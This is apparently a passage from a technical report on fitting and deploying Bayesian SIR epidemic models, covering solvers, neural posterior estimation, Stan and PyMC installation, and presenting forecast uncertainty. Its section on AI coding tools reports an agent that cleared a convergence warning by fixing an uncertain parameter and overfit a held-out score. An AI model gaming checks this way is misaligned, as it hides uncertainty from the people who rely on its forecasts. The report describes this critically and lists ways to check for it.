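Grinsztajn and colleagues report that following their advice on efficient coding cut the model's run time from three days to two hours. They call this an anecdote and don't say how much each change contributed. The run became 36 times as fast, but the number of equations fell only by a factor of about ten, so rewriting the starting values may not account for all of the improvement.

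The last column of the table shows the adjoint method, a different way to get the gradient. Stan's *Adjoint ODE solver* describes how this method solves the $N$ original equations forward in time, then another $N+K$ equations backward from the last day to the first. Each extra parameter adds one equation instead of $N$. However, the backward pass needs the forward solution, so the solver must save it at checkpoints and interpolate between them.

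Because of this overhead, the number of equations is a poor predictor of which method is faster. JuliaHub's *Sensitivity Algorithms for Differential Equations with Automatic Differentiation (AD)*, a guide to solvers in the Julia language, gives the rule of thumb that forward differentiation is fastest below about 100 parameters. By that rule, very few SIR models need the adjoint method.

### Stiff equations and the choice of solver

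A solver adjusts the length of its time steps to keep the error below a set tolerance. For some equations, called stiff, the steps must be far shorter than accuracy alone would require. According to Stan's *Stiff ODEs*, this typically happens when one part of the system changes orders of magnitude more slowly than another.

A high recovery rate forces the simplest solver to take very short steps. If infectious people only recover, so that $dI/dt=-\gamma I$, a step of length $\delta$ multiplies $I$ by $1-\gamma\delta$. With the school's $\gamma$ of 0.54 per day and half-day steps, the factor is 0.73, close to the correct 0.76. With $\gamma=50$ per day and the same steps, it is −24, so the computed $I$ changes sign and becomes 24 times larger in size at every step. To prevent this, the solver has to keep its steps below about an hour, even after $I$ has fallen almost to zero and is barely changing.

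An implicit solver instead calculates the new value using the slope at the end of the step. The factor is then $1/(1+\gamma\delta)$, or 1/26 in this example, and the solution stays stable at any step length. Each step takes more computation because the solver has to solve an equation to find the new value.

Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend starting with Stan's RK45 solver, which suits non-stiff equations and is usually faster, and switching to BDF, an implicit solver, if the system turns out to be stiff. Stan also has a CKRK solver for rapidly changing solutions, which might suit a model with an abrupt lockdown. PyMC's *Ordinary differential equations (ODEs)* warns that the library's built-in solver may be slow and recommends an add-on, sunode, as much faster.

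It's hard to know in advance whether a model is stiff, because stiffness depends on the parameter values. A model can be easy to solve near the posterior but very hard to solve at the extreme values a chain may reach during warm-up. Wide priors make such values more likely. For example, the very wide normal prior from Karami and colleagues' toolbox gives a 5% probability to recovery rates above 20 per day. Tighter priors and sensible starting points help chains avoid these values. Limiting the number of solver steps also helps, because Stan stops solving and rejects the proposal when it reaches the limit. Grinsztajn and colleagues advise most users to leave the error tolerances at their defaults.

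### Laptops, clusters and parallel chains

Separate chains don't need to communicate, so a computer with four free cores can run four chains in about the time of one. Each additional chain saves less time, because every chain needs its own warm-up. Four parallel chains, each with 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 draws, take as long as 2,000 iterations of one chain. Spreading the same 4,000 draws over 40 chains requires ten times as many cores but only reduces the time to that of 1,100 iterations.

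A laptop is enough for a basic SIR model. In 2019, Chatzilena and colleagues needed 13.6 minutes to fit one to the school outbreak, but they ran five chains of 100,500 iterations. The stochastic version took 47.7 minutes, 3.5 times as long. At the basic model's speed, the four chains of 2,000 iterations that Grinsztajn and colleagues used would take about 15 seconds.

A cluster becomes useful when one fit takes hours or when a project needs hundreds of fits. Simulation-based calibration with 1,000 datasets would take about four hours at 15 seconds per fit, which a laptop can do overnight. At two hours per fit, it would take 83 days on one machine or less than a day on 100 machines. Fits to different datasets are independent, so they can run in parallel with almost no loss of efficiency, as can forecasts for separate cities.

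### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation replaces the sampler with a neural network. It has three steps:

1. Draw many parameter sets from the prior, and simulate an epidemic from each.
2. Train a network that takes an epidemic's counts as input and returns a probability distribution for the parameters. The training rewards high probability for the parameters that really produced each simulated epidemic.
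3. Give the trained network the real counts, and take draws from the distribution it returns.

With $M$ simulated pairs of parameters $\theta_j$ and counts $y_j$, training adjusts the network's weights $w$ to minimise

$$-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log q_w(\theta_j\mid y_j),$$

where $q_w$ is the density that the network returns.

The example of an outbreak that can only be slow or fast shows why the network's output approximates the posterior. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 simulated outbreaks are slow and 200 are fast, in line with the prior, and that the observed counts occur in 5% of the slow outbreaks and 50% of the fast ones. The counts then appear in 40 slow simulations and 100 fast ones. Given these counts, the network's best estimate of the probability that the outbreak is fast is 100/140, or 0.71, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

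For continuous parameters, the network is usually a *normalizing flow*. It starts with draws from a standard normal distribution, then shifts, stretches and bends them by amounts that depend on the counts. Every transformation is reversible, so the program can also compute the density that training requires. The formula gives overconfident estimates a large loss. For example, if a true transmission rate lies 0.1 from the centre of a normal density, the loss is about 0.9 for a standard deviation of 1, −0.9 for 0.1, and 46 for 0.01.

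The method needs only a simulator, not a likelihood or a gradient, and the simulations can all run in parallel. Once trained, the same network can also be used for many datasets, which is called *amortisation*. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) points out that MCMC and approximate Bayesian computation have to start again for each dataset. But the accuracy of the result depends on the training, and a network can be badly wrong on real data that look unlike any of the simulations.

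### German intensive-care data

In *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*, Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026) compared this method with MCMC on the number of COVID-19 patients in German intensive care from April to December 2020. Their model has eight compartments: susceptible, exposed, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, severely ill, critically ill, recovered and dead. The data measure only the critically ill. They estimated the average times spent in five of the compartments, the relative infectiousness of people with symptoms, and a series of contact reductions. This made eight parameters for each 31-day window and 21 for a 201-day window.

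The MCMC runs used a PyMC sampler that needs no gradients and bases its proposals on the history of the chains. Each run had 16 chains, with 100,000 draws kept per chain for the short windows and a million for the long one, after tuning periods of the same length. The network was trained on 50,000 simulations for the short windows and 100,000 for the long one, and the whole procedure was repeated 16 times. The table gives the root mean square error, in patients, between each method's average fitted curve and the data.

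| Window | MCMC time (seconds) | Network time (seconds) | MCMC error | Network error, mean (standard deviation over 16 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days from 24 April | 1,080 | 71 | 32 | 66 (26) |
| 31 days from 1 October | 1,090 | 61 | 14 | 86 (55) |
| 31 days from 10 November | 1,070 | 60 | 18 | 99 (66) |
| 201 days from 24 April | 19,102 | 157 | 23 | 326 (136) |

The network was 15 to 18 times as fast as MCMC on the short windows and about 120 times as fast on the long one. But its error was two to six times as large on the short windows and 14 times as large on the long one, and its intervals were generally wider. Bazarova and colleagues nevertheless describe its predictive performance as comparable to that of MCMC.

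MCMC ran on a 32-core processor, while the network trained on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful graphics card that few health departments own. Bazarova and colleagues call the result a practical comparison of waiting times, not a pure test of the algorithms. The hardware doesn't explain the whole difference in time, because for each short window MCMC had to solve the equations about 3.2 million times and the network method only 50,000 times. A shorter MCMC run might have been enough in the first window, where R-hat was at most 1.001.

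The network's times are totals for a single run. They include drawing from the trained network, since Bazarova and colleagues attribute some slow runs to that step, and apparently the simulations too. They don't include the search for good settings, which covered three numbers of simulations and a range of batch sizes (the number of simulations the training uses at a time). That search judged settings partly by their agreement with MCMC. A team that adopts the network to avoid MCMC won't have that comparison, and a poor choice of settings can greatly increase the error. On the first window, using a batch size of 900 instead of 14,400 raised the average error from 66 to 154 and its standard deviation from 26 to 385.

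MCMC failed to converge on the long window. R-hat was above 1.01 for all 21 parameters and reached 1.61, so these draws can't show whether the network's parameter estimates are right. The 16 chains agreed better on the number of patients, with R-hat values between 1.01 and 1.25. The network's error of 326 patients can still be compared fairly with MCMC's error of 23, because both are measured against the real data. Neither method was satisfactory on this window, because MCMC did not converge and the network, though quick, fitted the data poorly.

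Some of the network's error may be avoidable. Bazarova and colleagues trained it on smooth curves without observation noise, so the real, noisy series was unlike its training data. Adding noise to the simulated curves would take almost no extra computing time. The researchers suggest that the missing noise also explains the wide intervals, but this seems doubtful, because 31 exact values should determine eight parameters more precisely than noisy ones would. Imperfect training is a more likely cause.

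The comparison doesn't show how well HMC would have performed. Bazarova and colleagues avoided gradients because computing them is slow for this model. With eight compartments and 21 unknown inputs, the $N+NK$ rule gives 176 equations to solve instead of eight. But HMC usually needs far fewer iterations, especially when parameters are strongly correlated, as they were in the long window. The study also didn't forecast later counts, so it can't show how much the extra error would matter in a forecast.

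### When training pays off

If training takes $T$ minutes and MCMC takes $m$ minutes per dataset, a network that gives nearly instant answers saves time after about $T/m$ datasets. For a small SIR model that Stan fits in 15 seconds, ten minutes of training would save time only after 40 datasets. A network is more useful when MCMC is slow.

Mao and Deardon (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models*, timed both methods on the same processor. They simulated SIR epidemics among 500 people with known locations, with the risk of infection falling with distance. The table gives times for their more accurate network, which used each person's location and infection time. A simpler network used only the daily number of infections.

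| What the data contain | Training, once | MCMC, per epidemic | Epidemics needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All infection times, with a known infectious period | 32 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 |
| All infection times, but no recovery times | 24 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 |
| Only some of the infections | 22 minutes | 108 minutes | 1 |

After training, the networks analysed each epidemic in less than 0.4 seconds. Analysing 1,000 test epidemics with missing infections would take the network about five minutes and MCMC 75 days. This speed makes it practical to check calibration on a large scale. The networks' 95% intervals contained the true values 95% to 97% of the time, although the more accurate network's intervals were slightly too wide at the lower end.

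MCMC was the most accurate method when it converged, but when infections were missing, it converged for only 65 of 100 epidemics. Mao and Deardon also tested the networks on real data from 1,177 British farms in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Both networks recovered the reproduction number that MCMC had estimated, but the network that used locations differed from MCMC in its estimate of the rate at which transmission falls with distance.

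In weekly forecasting, each new week lengthens the series, and a network trained on ten weeks of counts can't accept eleven without changes. The modeller has to retrain it or design it from the start for series of different lengths. A change to the priors or the equations also requires new training, so the seven versions of the Swiss model would have needed seven networks.

Wieland and colleagues trained a new network for each experiment, so their timings don't include the time that reusing a trained network could save. Their network was still about ten times as fast as particle MCMC on the stochastic SEIR model with two virus variants. But it used 20 processor cores, while particle MCMC used four, one for each chain, so the network was only about twice as fast per core.

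Accuracy was closer here than in the German study, and both methods fitted the simulated epidemics about equally well. On the two-variant model, the network's posteriors were wider, and its 95% intervals contained the true values 95% of the time, compared with 92% for particle MCMC. Wieland and colleagues suspect that particle MCMC explored the tails too little, since its effective sample sizes were low for several datasets. On the simple SIR model, particle MCMC worked well and the network did worse, with the bias in $\beta$ described earlier. On real data from Ethiopia, particle MCMC had the slightly better predictive score.

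A network's draws can also serve as starting points for several MCMC chains, which then refine the answer for one dataset, as in Li and Tang (2026), *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*. The chains begin near plausible parameter values, which can help them explore several separate peaks if the network has found them. This is slower than using the network alone, because the chains have to run again for every new dataset.

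### Approximate Bayesian computation and variational inference

Approximate Bayesian computation, which Rama and colleagues used in London, also needs only a simulator. It is easier to program than a neural network but discards most of its simulations. If one parameter set in 10,000 gives an epidemic close enough to the data, keeping 1,000 sets takes 10 million simulations. Accepting looser matches saves time but usually makes the posterior too wide. The modeller also has to choose which features of the epidemic to compare, and Wieland and colleagues warn that hand-picked features can be uninformative. The method is mainly useful for models whose likelihood is too hard to compute.

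Variational inference replaces sampling with a search through a family of simple distributions, usually normal ones on a transformed scale, for the one closest to the posterior. Stan's basic version treats the parameters as independent, which tends to make the intervals too narrow. If two parameters with a normal posterior have a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation only 44% of the correct value.

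Chatzilena and colleagues tried this version on the school outbreak. It took 19 seconds, but its 95% interval for the transmission rate was 1.86 to 1.93, about a third as wide as the 1.78 to 2.00 from HMC. In the stochastic model, the upper limit for $R_0$ fell from 5.79 to 4.60, so the method excluded many of the more severe possibilities. The results also depended heavily on the starting values, which they took from the HMC results. For repeated fits during an outbreak, they suggest doing one careful initial fit, possibly with HMC, and using its results as starting values for the next fit.

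Variational inference was 43 times as fast as HMC in this comparison, mostly because HMC was run for half a million iterations. With the shorter chains that Grinsztajn and colleagues used, HMC would have taken about 15 seconds, slightly less than variational inference.

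## Software, data and skills needed to run the method

Stan and PyMC are free, and a basic SIR model runs on an ordinary laptop, so the main cost is staff time. Installing the software and fitting a first model may take a day or two, but keeping a weekly forecast running takes much longer.

### Installing Stan

Stan is a language of its own, but most people use it from R or Python. They write the model in a text file, then load the data and plot the results in the language they already know. Stan's *Getting Started* describes what happens to the text file:

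1. Stan's own compiler, stanc, checks the model and translates it into C++.
2. A C++ compiler, which a utility called Make controls, turns the translation into a program the computer can run.
3. R or Python runs the program on the data.
4. The program saves the draws from each chain.

Compiled C++ is fast, but the computer needs Make and a compiler that supports C++17, the 2017 version of the language. Without them, the R or Python package may install normally and then fail on the first model. The R interface CmdStanR reports a missing compiler or "make" tool, as the error messages in Stan's *test install* show.

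| System | How to get the compiler and Make |
|---|---|
| Linux (Debian or Ubuntu) | `sudo apt-get install build-essential` |
| Mac | Install Xcode from the App Store, then run `xcode-select --install` |
| Windows | Install Rtools, or use conda |
| Any of these | `conda install -c conda-forge cmdstanpy` installs Stan and the compiler together |

Conda, a free package manager, is usually the easiest way to install Stan. It keeps Stan and its compiler in a separate folder, so staff can often install them without administrator rights, which many health department employees don't have.

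On Windows, people often install the wrong version of Rtools. It has to match the version of R, according to a reply in *How do I link Rtools and rstan?*. In *RStan Installation problems, missing stable version for installation?*, a user with R 4.4.3 had installed Rtools43 instead of Rtools44 and kept seeing a message that Rtools was missing. Updates can also break a working installation. Mac users, for example, often have to rebuild Stan after updating Xcode.

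For a new project, CmdStanR or CmdStanPy is the safest choice. Both run CmdStan, the command-line version of Stan. The older RStan package still works, but the copy on CRAN, R's main package library, is often far out of date. PyStan no longer has active support.

Stan's installation guide suggests testing the installation with a small model, `bernoulli.stan`, which estimates a probability from ten yes-or-no results, two of them yes. With its uniform prior, the exact posterior mean is 3/12, or 0.25. If the draws average about 0.25, the compiler and the sampler both work.

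When something fails, the source of the error message helps locate the problem. A message from stanc means a mistake in the model file, and one from the C++ compiler means a problem with the compiler's installation. If the program runs but is very slow, the model probably suits the data poorly.

### A first SIR model in Stan

This program fits the school outbreak with the priors of Grinsztajn and colleagues:

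```stan
functions {
  vector sir(real t, vector y, real beta, real gamma, real N) {
    real infections = beta * y[1] * y[2] / N;
    real recoveries = gamma * y[2];
    return [-infections, infections - recoveries, recoveries]';
  }
}
data {
  int<lower=1> T;
  array[T] int<lower=0> in_bed;
  array[T] real days;
  vector[3] y0;
  real N;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0> beta;
  real<lower=0> gamma;
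  real<lower=0> phi_inv;
}
transformed parameters {
  array[T] vector[3] y = ode_rk45(sir, y0, 0, days, beta, gamma, N);
}
model {
  phi_inv ~ exponential(5);
  gamma ~ normal(0.4, 0.5);
  beta ~ normal(2, 1);
  in_bed ~ neg_binomial_2(y[, 2], 1 / phi_inv);
}
```

The `functions` block contains the three SIR equations. The `data` block lists what the user supplies: 14 counts, the days 1 to 14, the starting values (762, 1 and 0) and the population of 763. The last line of the `model` block is the likelihood, and the three lines above it are the priors. In Python, four more lines compile the program, run it and print the estimates:

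```python
from cmdstanpy import CmdStanModel
model = CmdStanModel(stan_file="sir.stan")
fit = model.sample(data="school.json", chains=4, seed=1)
print(fit.summary(), fit.diagnose())
```

The means should be close to 1.73 for `beta` and 0.54 for `gamma`.

The program is short, but a mistake in it can be hard to notice. For example, if the data were new cases instead of boys in bed, comparing them with `y[, 2]` would be wrong, but the program would still run and probably produce a smooth curve and narrow intervals.

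### Installing PyMC

With PyMC, the model, data cleaning and plots can all go in one Python script. It was difficult to install for years because PyMC3 relied on Theano, a library that had to compile code against Intel's linear-algebra library, MKL. According to an old PyMC guide, this was hard to set up, especially on Windows and Mac, and the developers strongly discouraged installation with pip, Python's standard installer. The command `pip install pymc` installed the outdated version 2.3.

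Theano's successor, PyTensor, has a milder form of the problem. It looks for a BLAS library, which does fast matrix arithmetic. PyTensor's *Troubleshooting* says that it usually finds one when installed with conda but usually doesn't when installed with pip. Without one, PyTensor can use slower routines that give the same answers. A three-compartment SIR model contains little matrix arithmetic, so the delay would be small, but a model with a Gaussian process for transmission could become much slower.

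Version 6.0, which came out on 13 May 2026, largely removed these difficulties. It uses Numba by default, a tool that translates Python into machine code as the program runs and comes with its own compiler. The release notes from PyMC describe the library as safe to install with pip. A draft of PyMC's *Installation* page for version 6 says that users no longer need to set up a compiler or BLAS, and recommends one command:

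```console
pip install "pymc[nutpie]"
```

This also installs nutpie, a NUTS sampler that is typically about twice as fast as PyMC's own. The current release, PyMC 6.4.0, dates from 1 November 2026.

The Geneva antibody survey makes a good test model, because its posterior has an exact formula:

```python
import pymc as pm
with pm.Model():
    p = pm.Beta("p", 1, 1)
    pm.Binomial("positives", n=775, p=p, observed=83)
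    draws = pm.sample()
print(pm.stats.summary(draws))
```

The mean should be close to 84/777, or 10.8%, and a 95% interval should run from about 9% to 13%.

### What PyMC 6 leaves to the user

Sunode, the faster equation solver for an SIR model, is still installed separately, and a team should test it with its version of PyMC before relying on it. The team can instead simulate the epidemic in fixed steps, such as a quarter of a day, which needs no solver but is less accurate if the steps are too long.

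Version 6 also broke older code. It came with a new version of ArviZ, which jessegrabowski predicted would "break everything for sure" in *Updates examples for new major releases of pymc/pytensor/arviz*, listing dozens of PyMC's own tutorials to check. A beginner who copies a tutorial from 2024 may get errors unrelated to the model.

Some software changes affect results without stopping the program. For example, an old forecasting script might fit a model with random changes in transmission, then replace the dates with future ones and generate predictions. PyMC used to draw new values for any unknowns that depended on the replaced data. Version 6 keeps the old values and prints a warning, unless the user specifies which variables to redraw. Installing nutpie also shortens the default warm-up from 1,000 iterations to 400. That is usually enough for nutpie, but it means two computers will use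 different defaults if only one has nutpie installed.

Stan may also stop requiring a compiler. A thread on Stan's forum, active in October 2026, describes Stanli, an interpreter that runs Stan programs from Python or in a web browser and is often faster than CmdStan. An interpreter runs a program without first producing a separate compiled file. Stanli is very new, so a health department shouldn't depend on it yet.

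### BayesianFitForecast, a toolbox that writes the Stan code

Karami and colleagues built BayesianFitForecast for people who don't want to program in Stan. The user fills in an options file with the compartments, equations, priors and type of noise, and puts the counts in an Excel file. The toolbox writes the Stan program, runs it, and saves the estimates and forecasts as tables and figures. It also has a web interface.

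The software is harder to install than it may seem. Karami and colleagues ask for R, RStudio, Rtools, Java and nine R packages. One package, RStan, requires the computer to compile C++ code, although the user never sees it. Java is probably needed only for xlsx, which handles Excel files. Another package on the list, openxlsx, does the same job without Java.

The paper also warns of errors with R 4.5 or later and with Stan 2.36 or later, but a few lines earlier it recommends R versions up to and including 4.5, so R 4.4 is the safer choice. Stan (2026) had reached version 2.39 by 19 May, so the toolbox may not run with the newest versions of R and Stan. CRAN's outdated copy of RStan may therefore be a better choice than the latest release. The toolbox's August 2026 release may have removed some of these limits.

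The options file reduces the programming needed but adds risks. It identifies parameters by position, so the priors must be in the same order as the parameters. In the SEIR example, `params2` is the recovery rate and `params3` the incubation rate. If a user swaps their priors, the program still runs, because both are valid distributions for a positive number, but each rate gets the other's prior. Two runs that differ only in their priors may also save to the same folder, so results can be lost. Karami and colleagues advise giving each run its own name.

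The toolbox still saves a lot of work for a student or an epidemiologist who knows the equations but not Stan. But the user has to make the same modelling decisions as a Stan programmer, and should read the generated Stan file before trusting a forecast.

### Packages with a ready-made model

Other packages supply most of the model. The R package rstanarm comes with its regression models already compiled, so users don't need a compiler, but they can't change the models' structure. The package brms lets users build a wider range of regressions, so it requires a compiler.

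For epidemics, epidemia offers a similar bargain. The user writes a regression formula for the reproduction number, such as `R(region, date) ~ 1 + lockdown`, and the package supplies the rest of the model. It has no infectious compartment. It calculates new infections from earlier ones with a *renewal equation*:

$$i_t = R_t \sum_{s\ge 1} g_s\, i_{t-s},$$

where $i_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, $R_t$ is the reproduction number and $g_s$ is the share of transmission that happens $s$ days after infection. If there were 100 infections yesterday and 80 the day before, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and a reproduction number of 1.5, today's infections are 1.5 × (60 + 32) = 138.

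Epidemia suits a team that wants to compare control measures across many regions, because its formula can let regions share information. It is less suitable for questions that depend on particular compartments, such as people in intensive care or people whose immunity is fading. Installing it from source also requires a C++ compiler.

EpiNow2 also uses a renewal equation and is more convenient for routine tracking of a reproduction number. A team that needs a particular SIR or SEIR structure is usually better off with a short Stan program that its staff understand.

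### The work that continues every week

**Data cleaning** requires someone to notice when a laboratory has sent two days of results at once, a district has changed its case definition, or a zero means "no report" instead of "no cases". Otherwise, the model fits these as if they were real changes in the epidemic.

Late reports keep changing the most recent counts, so a team should save a dated copy of the data every week. If the team tests its model only on final data, the model uses information that no forecaster had at the time and will look more accurate than it would have been in real use.

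A prior set last winter may be wrong for a new variant or after a vaccination campaign. Changing the prior can change the forecast, so the team should record the reason for the change and compare the forecasts from the old and new priors at least once.

**Software versions.** PyMC had 12 releases between 21 December 2025 and 23 July 2026, according to the piwheels release list *pymc*. A team should pin its versions by recording the exact version of every package and installing the same ones each time. It can then upgrade between epidemic seasons, after checking that the old and new versions give nearly the same forecast from the same data.

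If a chain fails on the morning of the weekly report, someone has to decide whether to rerun it, change the model or publish nothing. It helps to agree on this in advance. Otherwise, people may be strongly tempted to rerun the chain with new random seeds until the warnings go away.

A reviewer should be able to reproduce the forecast from the saved data, code, software versions and random seed. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) cites an audit that could reproduce only a small fraction of the COVID-era modelling studies it sampled.

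The hardest person to find is probably someone who knows statistics, programming and the local surveillance system. Free software helps poorer countries and small health departments, but software is the smallest part of the cost. If the only person who understands the model leaves, the forecasts usually stop.

### What AI coding tools can do

AI coding tools can do much of the programming. A data scientist who fits Bayesian models a few times a year says that the repetitive code around the model is the biggest burden and that a language model wrote nearly all of it (comment on Bob Carpenter, *Alchemize*, 2026). Users in the *AutoStan* thread on Stan's forum report similar help getting real data into the form a Stan program expects.

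*AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-English description of a model into an MCMC program. The system assembles the program from tested components, then checks that it compiles, looks for more than twenty common mistakes, and runs it on simulated data. If a check fails, the AI revises the code, with up to five attempts. All 136 test models eventually passed, and nearly all of those with an existing reference program gave posteriors that matched the reference.

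The programs were much worse without the checks on meaning and results. Of 80 programs for 16 models, 43 passed the check for common mistakes, and only 28 of those also passed the test on simulated data. The model most like an SIR model uses differential equations to describe a drug in the body, and two of its five programs passed both checks. These figures probably overstate the risk for someone who asks an AI to write a Stan model, because Stan supplies the sampler and these programs had to assemble one. Newer AI models may also do better. Zou and colleagues warn that programs that pass can still contain errors, and they recommend comparing important results with an established system such as Stan.

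**Faster code.** AI can also translate a working model into a faster language. In 2026, Thomas Wiecki, a core PyMC developer, announced Alchemize, a tool that uses a language model to rewrite PyMC models in Rust. According to *Transalchemy*, PyMC Labs' description of the project, the tool calculates the log posterior density and its gradient at a set of test points in the original model, and the AI revises its Rust code until the values match. The translated models were 3.3 to 6.8 times as fast to evaluate as PyMC's Numba versions.

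None of the four models in that speed test contained differential equations, so the gain for an SIR model could be quite different. The school model takes about 15 seconds to fit, so translating it would take longer than the time saved. A translation checked only at ordinary recovery rates could still fail at the extreme ones that a chain may visit during warm-up. If the original model wrongly compares new cases with the number of people infectious, even a perfect translation will repeat that mistake.

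**Building epidemic models.** Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, found that asking a language model directly for a compartmental model often gave inconsistent structures. Their system, EpiAgent, first has the AI draw a diagram of the compartments and the flows between them. Before writing any code, it checks the diagram for errors such as a missing route from recovered back to susceptible when immunity fades. It later checks that no compartment becomes negative and that people don't appear or vanish. These checks are sensible for human modellers too. But EpiAgent fits the model by minimising squared error, so it gives one best set of parameters and no posterior. A team that wants a probabilistic forecast would still have to add the priors, likelihood and sampler.

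Gozzi and colleagues tested AI agents on Epydemix, a Python package for stochastic epidemic models that uses approximate Bayesian computation instead of MCMC. They added a layer that lists the available models, checks each set-up before running it and saves the settings with the results. In four runs of a study of vaccination in Italy, an agent with this layer took about ten minutes and cost $2.98 on average, compared with about 14 minutes and $4.89 without it.

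The agent chose the same type of model in all four runs, but it filled gaps in the instructions with different vaccination rates and different lengths of contact restrictions. The instructions also described a vaccine that "reduces transmission", which could mean that vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus or less likely to pass it on. The agent used the first meaning, as Gozzi and colleagues intended. The tests mostly measured cost and consistency, so they don't show how often an agent's epidemic model is right.

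**Improving a model automatically.** Dürr (2026), in *AutoStan*, let an agent write a Stan model, fit it, score it on data held back from the fit, and keep only the changes that improved the score. The agent did well on five datasets, none of them about epidemics. But on one simulated dataset, it added a bend to a straight-line relationship because the bend happened to improve the score. This kind of mistake would be even easier to make with only a few held-back weeks of one epidemic.

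In another case, the agent got an R-hat of 1.52 and resolved it by fixing an uncertain parameter at 10, a value it chose after looking at the data. That was reasonable for a regression with outliers, but fixing the reporting rate in an epidemic model to remove a warning could hide most of the forecast's uncertainty.

Before using AI-written code for a real forecast, someone who understands the model should therefore check at least the following:

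- Everyone who leaves one compartment enters another, unless the model includes deaths or travel.
- The likelihood compares the data with the right quantity, such as new infections for daily case counts.
- The priors mean what the team intended, including the convention for overdispersion.
- The program recovers known parameter values from simulated outbreaks.
- The AI hasn't fixed a parameter, narrowed a prior or dropped data to get rid of a warning.
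- The forecast includes observation noise if the team calls its range a prediction interval.

### Needs at three levels

The times and staff numbers below are rough estimates for a team that uses existing software and some AI help.

| | Teaching example | Weekly local forecast | National multi-region system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One complete series, such as the school's | Weekly or daily counts with dated copies, reporting delays and population; ideally an antibody survey | The same for every region, in a common format, with a record of changes in testing and case definitions |
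| Model | SIR with three unknowns | SEIR with a reporting rate and changing transmission | Regional models that share information, perhaps with age groups and travel |
| Software | Stan through conda, or PyMC through pip | Pinned versions, saved code and automatic checks | Scheduled runs, logs, a test system and a backup forecast |
| Computer | Laptop | Good laptop or one server | Cluster or cloud service |
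| People | One person with basic R or Python | One experienced modeller, a trained reviewer who can take over, and someone who knows the data | Several modellers, a software engineer, data staff and epidemiologists in contact with the regions |
| Time to build | One or two days | Several weeks, including tests on past data | Six months or more |
| Time to maintain | Almost none | About one day a week, more when the epidemic changes | Several full-time jobs |

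## Presenting forecast uncertainty to decision-makers

Most people who act on an epidemic forecast see only a chart or a few lines in a briefing, which may leave out the uncertainty. Tessema, Shahezian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards*, reviewed 69 Canadian COVID-19 dashboards and found that only one had a chart showing uncertainty, although the review wasn't limited to forecasts.

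### What policymakers ask for

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people in 46 countries and interviewed 13 about their use of forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. When asked what gave them confidence in a forecast, respondents in richer countries chose explicit uncertainty far more often than those in poorer ones. The last column shows how imprecise the estimates from such small samples are.

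| Country income group | Valued explicit uncertainty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 25 (72%) | 52% to 86% |
| Upper-middle | 10 of 12 (83%) | 55% to 95% |
| Lower-middle | 12 of 35 (34%) | 21% to 51% |
| Low | 3 of 13 (23%) | 8% to 50% |

The gap between the two richer groups and the two poorer ones is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain, but its size is uncertain.

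The survey's abstract also contains an error about how many respondents said that colleagues did not understand the modelling method. It gives 47% for the two poorer groups and 3% for high-income countries, but the detailed results give 32% in low-income, 22% in lower-middle-income and 15% in high-income countries. The 3% comes from a different question, about whether respondents understood the method themselves. The two poorer groups' figures on that question were 21% and 26%, which add up to 47%, so someone probably added two percentages that should have been averaged. Pooling the respondents in the poorer countries gives about 25% on either question. Understanding is still worse there than in high-income countries, but the figures for colleagues are about 25% and 15%.

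Christen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and a modelling conference, so their sample probably contains too many people who already know modellers. Respondents also had to recall events from up to five years earlier, and few politicians took part.

Health ministries in poorer countries also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. Interviewees there said they judged a forecast by its source and by what experts told them about it. In every income group, knowing the modellers' earlier work was one of the most common reasons for confidence, chosen by 62% to 76% of respondents.

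The interviewees found forecasts most useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests. A senior official in Iceland said decision-makers wanted to know whether things would get twice as bad, get half as bad or stay about the same. Respondents received scientific papers more often than they wanted, and policy briefs and graphs less often than they wanted.

These complaints predate the pandemic. In 2015, Doms, Kramer and Shaman surveyed 39 American public health practitioners for *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (2018). Two-thirds wanted models more relevant to their questions, and half wanted plainer language. Similar complaints also arise outside epidemics. For *From scientific models to decisions* (2025), Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers who deal with natural disasters in New Zealand.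 The scientists talked about data and model assumptions, while the decision-makers wanted to know what the uncertainty meant in practice.

### Medians, bands and sample curves

Hadley, Rich and colleagues asked 27 people in 12 countries and Hong Kong which charts had worked during the pandemic (*Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, 2025). Twelve were advisers or policymakers and 15 were modellers, so much of the evidence is about what modellers think policymakers liked.

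Nearly everyone asked for simple charts, usually a single curve with the past on the left and the forecast on the right, but they disagreed about how to draw the uncertainty. Many teams stopped showing a median because their audience fixed on its exact value. "We refused to show anyone a median!" one interviewee said. Modellers in New Zealand instead drew 10 to 15 simulated epidemics, chosen more or less at random, and Australian modellers did something similar. After seeing these charts regularly, Australian policymakers could tell when a week's forecast was unusually uncertain.

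During the Delta wave, South Korea's government found several estimates on one chart hard to interpret and wanted to know whether cases were going up or down. The modellers switched to a single best estimate for the Omicron wave. Advisers in New Zealand called charts with extremely wide intervals "crayon diagrams" because someone could have drawn them with a crayon.

Some preferences were less divisive. A horizontal line marking the number of intensive-care beds helped people interpret a curve, and Australian teams added a table with the probability of crossing such a line. Interviewees in Uganda and the United Kingdom said that policymakers understood doubling times more easily than the reproduction number, which requires remembering that 1 is the critical value. Teams also recommended using the same layout and axes each week, and greying out recent days with incomplete reports.

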